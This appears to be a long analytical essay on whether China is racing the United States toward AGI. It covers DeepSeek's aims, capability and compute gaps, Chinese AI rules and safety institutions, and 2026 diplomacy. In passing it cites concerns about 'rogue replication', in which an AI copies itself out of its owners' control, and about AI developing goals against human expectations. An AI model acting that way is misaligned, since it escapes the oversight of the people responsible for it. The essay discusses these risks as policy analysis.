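The critic asked Lovely what evidence would change his mind. Lovely answered that either government would be racing if it took a dramatic step, such as consolidating large amounts of compute in projects it had nationalised or contracted. He gave an example from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which almost half of China's AI compute goes to a single collective of companies, and asked the critic to suggest other thresholds. The critic suggested none and wrote that China's companies had "obviously caught up", whether or not there was a central plan,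 and that arguing about the word "race" was a way of avoiding that fact.

Eva_B's prediction about censorship was wrong. Chinese companies have released powerful models that mostly avoid forbidden subjects, and the government has tolerated the lapses. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

On chips, Eva_B was wrong about the limits but right about the shortage. DeepSeek said it trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, the weakened chip, and the training took roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-3's. Huawei now makes AI chips in China too, but far fewer than Chinese companies want.

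Gwern's record is better. The answer to the first question was arguably yes, since researchers around the world hurried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 within weeks, although OpenAI had shown the approach first. Gwern was right on the other two, as the best data centres were still American in November 2025 and the strongest models were still American in May 2026. Gwern's weakest claim was that nobody in China cared to invest in AGI.

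On public evidence, Lovely's test for a state-led race had still not been met by December 2026. If anything, Beijing was making it harder to assemble a huge cluster. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval before buying them, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips, though it might well refuse them if its priority was building its own chip industry. The drawback of Lovely's test is that it would detect a race only when the project was already enormous.

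"Caught up" was too strong, but the critic had a point, because people who want American companies to pause need to know what Chinese companies would do next, whether or not it counts as racing. One reply in the thread argued that a fast follower is a reason to slow down, and copying does get harder when there is less to copy. But that is reassuring only if Chinese companies couldn't make progress without an American lead to follow.

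### What DeepSeek is aiming for

The best evidence on this comes from a meeting that Liang held with potential investors in May 2026. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that a transcript leaked in July and that DeepSeek did not confirm it. Li and Wen (2026), reporters at the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, say that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published a version with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it, so names and numbers could be wrong.

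Liang said that DeepSeek worked only on the main line to AGI and treated its products as by-products. He described the route as a staircase, on which the previous year's step was getting models to reason in stages and the current one was agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The next would be models that keep learning after training. He then expected what he called a singularity, when a model could do everything people can, including developing its own next version, with robots coming last. The publication *elsewhere* (2026), which gathered remarks from the same meeting, quotes him saying that DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek, because that was the fastest way to AGI.

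This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and American labs have much the same plan. Liang was asking investors for money, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But he also told them that DeepSeek was a long way from putting profit first, which investors don't usually want to hear.

For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen experts how typical this was. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics called himself "an outlier" for thinking that Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most people suppose. He said that Moonshot, another leading lab, also calls AGI its goal, and that other companies talk about unleashing self-improvement on their earnings calls. But he also said these labs see themselves as fast followers that expect the Americans to do the hard work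 on security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and hope to use the results. If so, an American lead helps them with safety as well as capability.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said AI was now "far and away" the technology that Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to improve many industries. Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close, but Chinese leaders do not start from that question. Sheehan's account is compatible with Chorzempa's, because Sheehan is talking about the Party and Chorzempa about companies. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that Zhu Songchun's and Andrew Yao's emphasis on the physical world is common among Chinese scientists. Liang, who puts robots last, is closer to Silicon Valley's view.

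Gwern's and Hsu's description of a fast follower therefore fits China as a whole better than it fits DeepSeek. Yet even DeepSeek's near-term target was to follow more closely. Jigou Diaoyan Ji (2026), a Chinese finance account, reported that Liang hoped to cut the gap with the United States to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the compute.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary widely. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's work to be close to American models seven to ten months older, as Maginative reported in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. A year later, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought Chinese firms were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO: AI Chips for China Are Like Nukes for North Korea*. In spring 2026, Graylin said the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months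 to two or three. In May, Liang gave the largest estimate, 12 to 18 months, according to a summary by Ifeng Tech (2026).

Graylin and Liang are partly measuring different things. Graylin relies on test scores and the use of Chinese models, but many people use them because they are cheap. Liang knows how his own models are made, but he was explaining to investors why he needed more chips. Comparisons of public models also miss whatever American companies have built but not released. By December 2026 the best Chinese models had not caught up with the best public American ones, but they were some months behind rather than the two years Aschenbrenner gave.

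The gap in compute is much larger. According to Ifeng Tech's summary, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and is chasing the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. Liang said that matching the largest American models would take 50,000 of a newer Nvidia chip for training alone, and that DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies had a substantial lead in compute, while Chinese labs were close behind in model quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast from the paper that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages overstate the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use smuggled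 chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

If self-improvement takes a lot of compute, the Americans' larger supply could widen their lead from months to years. If it depends more on ideas, a company in Liang's position could overtake a leader that stopped.

### Granting the race

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, Scott Alexander accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and that America should win it, and asked how much safety rules would hinder the country.

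He estimated that America had ten times China's compute, worth a lead of one or two years. The main safety bills of the time asked the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the cost of the next big training run, which he expected to be tens of billions. People at AI labs told him that the full cost, including delay and extra staff, might be nearer 1% of the training run's cost. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. American companies could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut America's compute advantage to about two to one. He also thought that some safety rules would help America stay ahead,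 because they force companies to guard their models against theft.

The argument doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders want, so a hawk can accept it. But it is based mainly on the financial cost of safety, and in a close race time may matter more. If China is three months behind, a month of extra testing before each release uses up a third of the lead, however little the testing costs. Alexander's figures also cover only modest rules, not a pause, though he points out that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too.

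## Is China more cautious, and would it cooperate?

The dissenters also say that the Chinese government takes the dangers of AI more seriously than American hawks admit, and that it might agree to shared limits. Any government can make speeches about safety, so the best evidence of caution is behaviour that would be hard to explain without it. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, gives an example from climate policy. China has plenty of coal, so energy security alone would give it little reason to switch to other sources. Chan takes its enormous effort to do so as a sign that Chinese leaders worry about climate change.

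Official statements about AI are the weakest evidence that China is cautious, because they are easy to make. Regulations are stronger evidence if officials enforce them, since companies then have to spend time and money complying, and a new institution matters if it has staff and powers. The strongest evidence would be a Chinese lab or regulator holding back a valuable model because it was dangerous.

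### Statements and rules

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee published a decision on reform that called for a system to supervise AI safety. Matt Sheehan read this as a sign that concern about AI had reached the top of the Party. The decision was only a statement, but it carried more weight than a speech because ministries have to turn such decisions into policy. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, near lines on biosecurity and on food and drugs, which supports Sheehan's reading. But Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official writing about AI *anquan* may be worried about a system that escapes human control or about a rumour that embarrasses the Party.

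According to the LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A safety framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists two dangers that also worry Western labs: AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself out of its owners' control. The post takes both documents as a hint that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly kill large numbers of people soon. The emergency plan is weak evidence for this, because such plans have to cover unlikely disasters too. The framework is better evidence of what officials fear, but it is guidance that companies can legally ignore.

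China also has binding rules. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, complains that Americans expect the West to build a system of rules first and China to be the difficult last member, when China already has extensive rules, filing requirements and technical standards. Its rules for chatbots and other generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose public service could sway opinion must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. So regulators did not demand the perfect censorship that Eva_B expected would keep Chinese models weak.

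The 2023 rules have much less to do with dangerous capabilities. They exempt models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a lab could train a model able to design a pathogen and study it internally without seeking approval. The rules are still good evidence that Beijing will impose burdens on AI companies for something it cares about. It has a working system for checking models before release, and officials could add tests for weapons or loss of control.

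*Local detours on a narrow path*, an EA Forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, draws on a 2025 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, which described enforcement in China as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". In a campaign, officials crack down hard on whatever the leadership has just made a priority, then move on to something else.

### Institutions and labs

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 during an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and finds that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. The association does not appear to have the structure to test frontier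 models.

The association is a coalition of existing bodies, though, and some of those do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They check for answers that would damage China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. They think experts in the association, whose leaders include Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, are genuinely worried about catastrophe. The government probably backs the association mainly to gain a seat in international discussions.

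Lee, who works for an American think tank on technological competition, argues that these experts have far less power than two other groups in the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration want control over information. The planning and industry ministries want AI adopted quickly, and the AI+ plan aims for more than 90% use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030. Lee says Chinese officials argue about how to balance speed with control, rather than with safety as Americans do.

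Outsiders can see little of how Chinese labs handle safety. In 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, in which AI companies promised to assess their most advanced models for severe risks. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for such risks but does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are. Lee adds that a Chinese developer has more reason to fear politically sensitive output, which can endanger its business immediately, than a catastrophe some years away. Many of these companies also let anyone download their models, and they cannot recall a downloaded model if it proves dangerous.

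China's safety research looks healthier. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to spring 2024, and identified 11 research groups that had written a large share of them. But a lab gives up much less by publishing a paper than by delaying a model.

### "A better steward"

In an early exchange on the EA Forum, someone asked about the claim that China would rush ahead if America slowed down. One commenter answered that the evidence so far suggested China "might actually be a better steward of our global safety" than the United States, at least in AI. The commenter cited Chinese concern about climate change, along with two very weak kinds of evidence: Xi Jinping's slogan about a "community of common destiny" and science fiction films such as *The Wandering Earth*, in which China saves humanity.

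Another user asked whether anyone on a Chinese forum could suggest, without fear of censorship or worse, that America might be the better steward. The first commenter, who had taught at a Chinese university, said that few subjects were forbidden and that people there could talk freely about AI risk.

Chinese scientists can warn about AI in public. In July 2026 Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that AI could replace people and drive them extinct, according to the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang (2026). *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists the heads of the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai laboratory among the Chinese scientists who have spoken up most about safety. But someone who publicly accused the Party itself of handling AI recklessly would be taking a much bigger risk. Outsiders therefore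 hear the warnings that officials tolerate and may never hear about the failures, so it is hard to judge whether China's safety record is good or bad.

A third user, who had spent almost a decade in China, objected that its leaders could sound responsible without giving anything up, because the country was "nowhere near deploying anything significant". This user thought that if China were closer to AGI, its leaders would be promising to lead the world into it.

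Since this user raised that objection, China has come much closer to the frontier, and official warnings about AI have become more explicit, the opposite of what the user expected. The government also still rejects any slowdown. The objection was therefore wrong about what Chinese leaders would say, but it holds up well on whether they would accept restraint that required sacrifices.

### Lao Mein's assessment

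In 2023, after Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI, some people in AI safety hoped that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. Lao Mein, a LessWrong user in China, thought this was wishful thinking by people who did not understand the country, and wrote that "China wants to win." Lao Mein argued that rules on training data do not show that a government wants to limit AI, just as regulating nuclear power at home does not show that it wants nuclear disarmament.

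Lao Mein also said that few people in China worked on the problem. The only significant safety group, Concordia AI, was just trying to recruit and train others. Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical work on alignment, and its founder was paying for everything personally. Coworkers were willing to hear about AI risk. They said it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if someone paid well, then went back to work. Lao Mein advised hiring Chinese graduates at good salaries instead of making speeches, because a field without well-paid jobs would look like a game.

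The founder, Zhu Xiaohu, confirmed in the comments that a shortage of money was slowing the group down. Other commenters disagreed with the post. One said it contained almost no evidence, and that domestic nuclear regulation is at least some sign of interest in arms control. Another had given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety, which drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. A third asked why a government determined to win would propose rules that made large models harder to train. In reply to a separate comment about whether Beijing plans for the long term, Lao Mein wrote that Chinese experts did not yet think AI risk was a real issue.

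In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that, whether or not Beijing cares about extinction, the Party might agree to stop training big new models if the United States offered to do the same. The commenter's reason was that the Party sees AI as a threat to stability, and a model from an American company threatens stability as much as a Chinese one. Lao Mein disagreed, arguing that China was behind, so a freeze would lock it into second place, and "to tie is to lose". Lao Mein also thought chatbots were no great danger to the Party, because people had to register with their real identity before posting online.

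Lao Mein's account of the field's size was out of date within about a year, given the research that Concordia counted. The reply about freezing the race has held up better, because a Chinese government that feels it is behind still has strong reasons to refuse a freeze.

### What offers of dialogue are worth

People who hope for cooperation can point to China's record of taking part in international discussions of AI. By spring 2024 it had signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, issued a joint statement on AI with France and pursued official talks with the United States. Chinese and Western experts had also held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI since 2022, two of them on the safety of frontier systems. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a further sign of willingness, because China has traditionally preferred to discuss these issues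 at the United Nations. This evidence is enough to support Sourbut's plea not to rule out cooperation.

Attending meetings requires little commitment, however, and can serve other purposes. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat China's AI diplomacy as a challenge to American influence. A government can want both influence and a useful agreement, so this does not settle whether China would sign one.

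Even if China signed an agreement, it might not keep it. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses the history of Chinese financial regulation to argue that agencies that look independent lose their independence when political priorities change. Regulators who cannot consistently uphold national law would struggle to enforce a treaty. This would matter most if the Party's leaders wanted to cheat, since obedient regulators could help enforce a treaty the leaders wanted to work.

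Each side would also have to check that the other was complying. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. A limit on training large models looks more like the underground case, since satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

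Many Americans describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic is real, but he doubted that superintelligence would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage". He said nuclear security specialists have great trouble believing that it could disable a country's nuclear forces. If they are right, coming second would be much less frightening, and waiting would be less risky for both governments.

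There is much suspicion on the Chinese side too. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that safety talks could become another way to contain China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his job within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway, and calls this a "cruel arms race". He also writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one engineer, but many Americans who feel they have to race reason the same way.

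Thorbecke suggests a modest aim for talks, that each government learn what the other fears and how it is responding. Chan thinks cooperation will come only if Chinese policymakers see AI safety as their own problem, as they came to see climate change, rather than as a foreign demand.

### The events of 2026

In April, US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI with Chinese scientists, and critics attacked it. The scientists were willing to take part, but that isn't evidence that their government would cooperate. The attacks suggest that American politicians face criticism for talking to Chinese experts.

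In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk in a journal with ties to the Cyberspace Administration. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and stir up confrontation. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, without accusing anyone of using them against China. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more home-grown technology, and he did not propose slowing down. The essay is strong evidence that China's security services take AI seriously as a threat to the Party, but it gives little reason to hope for a pause.

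Lee reports that the same month, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as "fearmongering". The plan would eventually have included China. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms. But the plan's chip restrictions would have kept China behind, so the refusal is weak evidence about how Beijing would answer an offer on equal terms.

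A deeper reason for the refusal may be Beijing's confidence in its own control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a belief in Beijing that the state could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that believes this can take the risks seriously and still see no need to slow down.

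Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, both under the name "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Neither agreed to slow AI development. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Earlier that month he had told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The lack of a pause is therefore hard to blame on China alone, because the American president did not want one either.

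The strongest Chinese statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Five days later, the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautioned that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, that the article may be the journal's own view and not a change in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Still, the article shows that the central fear of the AI safety community can now appear in the Party's own journal, which undercuts the claim that the idea is foreign to Chinese politics.

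On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump told a press conference the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs noted. The agreement was also partly old, since Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's remark is a clear change of tone from September, but it leaves open what the guardrails would forbid and how anyone would check them. A LessWrong commenter once wrote that Xi might well take AI risk seriously if an American president personally asked him to, but did not expect that to happen. Trump has now discussed AI with Xi twice in three months, though he has spent much of that time playing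 down the risk himself.

jacquesthibs also had the impression that Chinese AI companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In forum slang, this means they believe that AGI is coming soon and matters enormously, but do not expect superintelligence. If so, they would have less reason to fear losing control, because a machine about as capable as a person seems easier to stop than one far beyond us. The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

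Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), is pursuing recursive self-improvement despite seeing a danger in it. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026), he calls it a critical route to AGI and warns that it would create new risks for human oversight.
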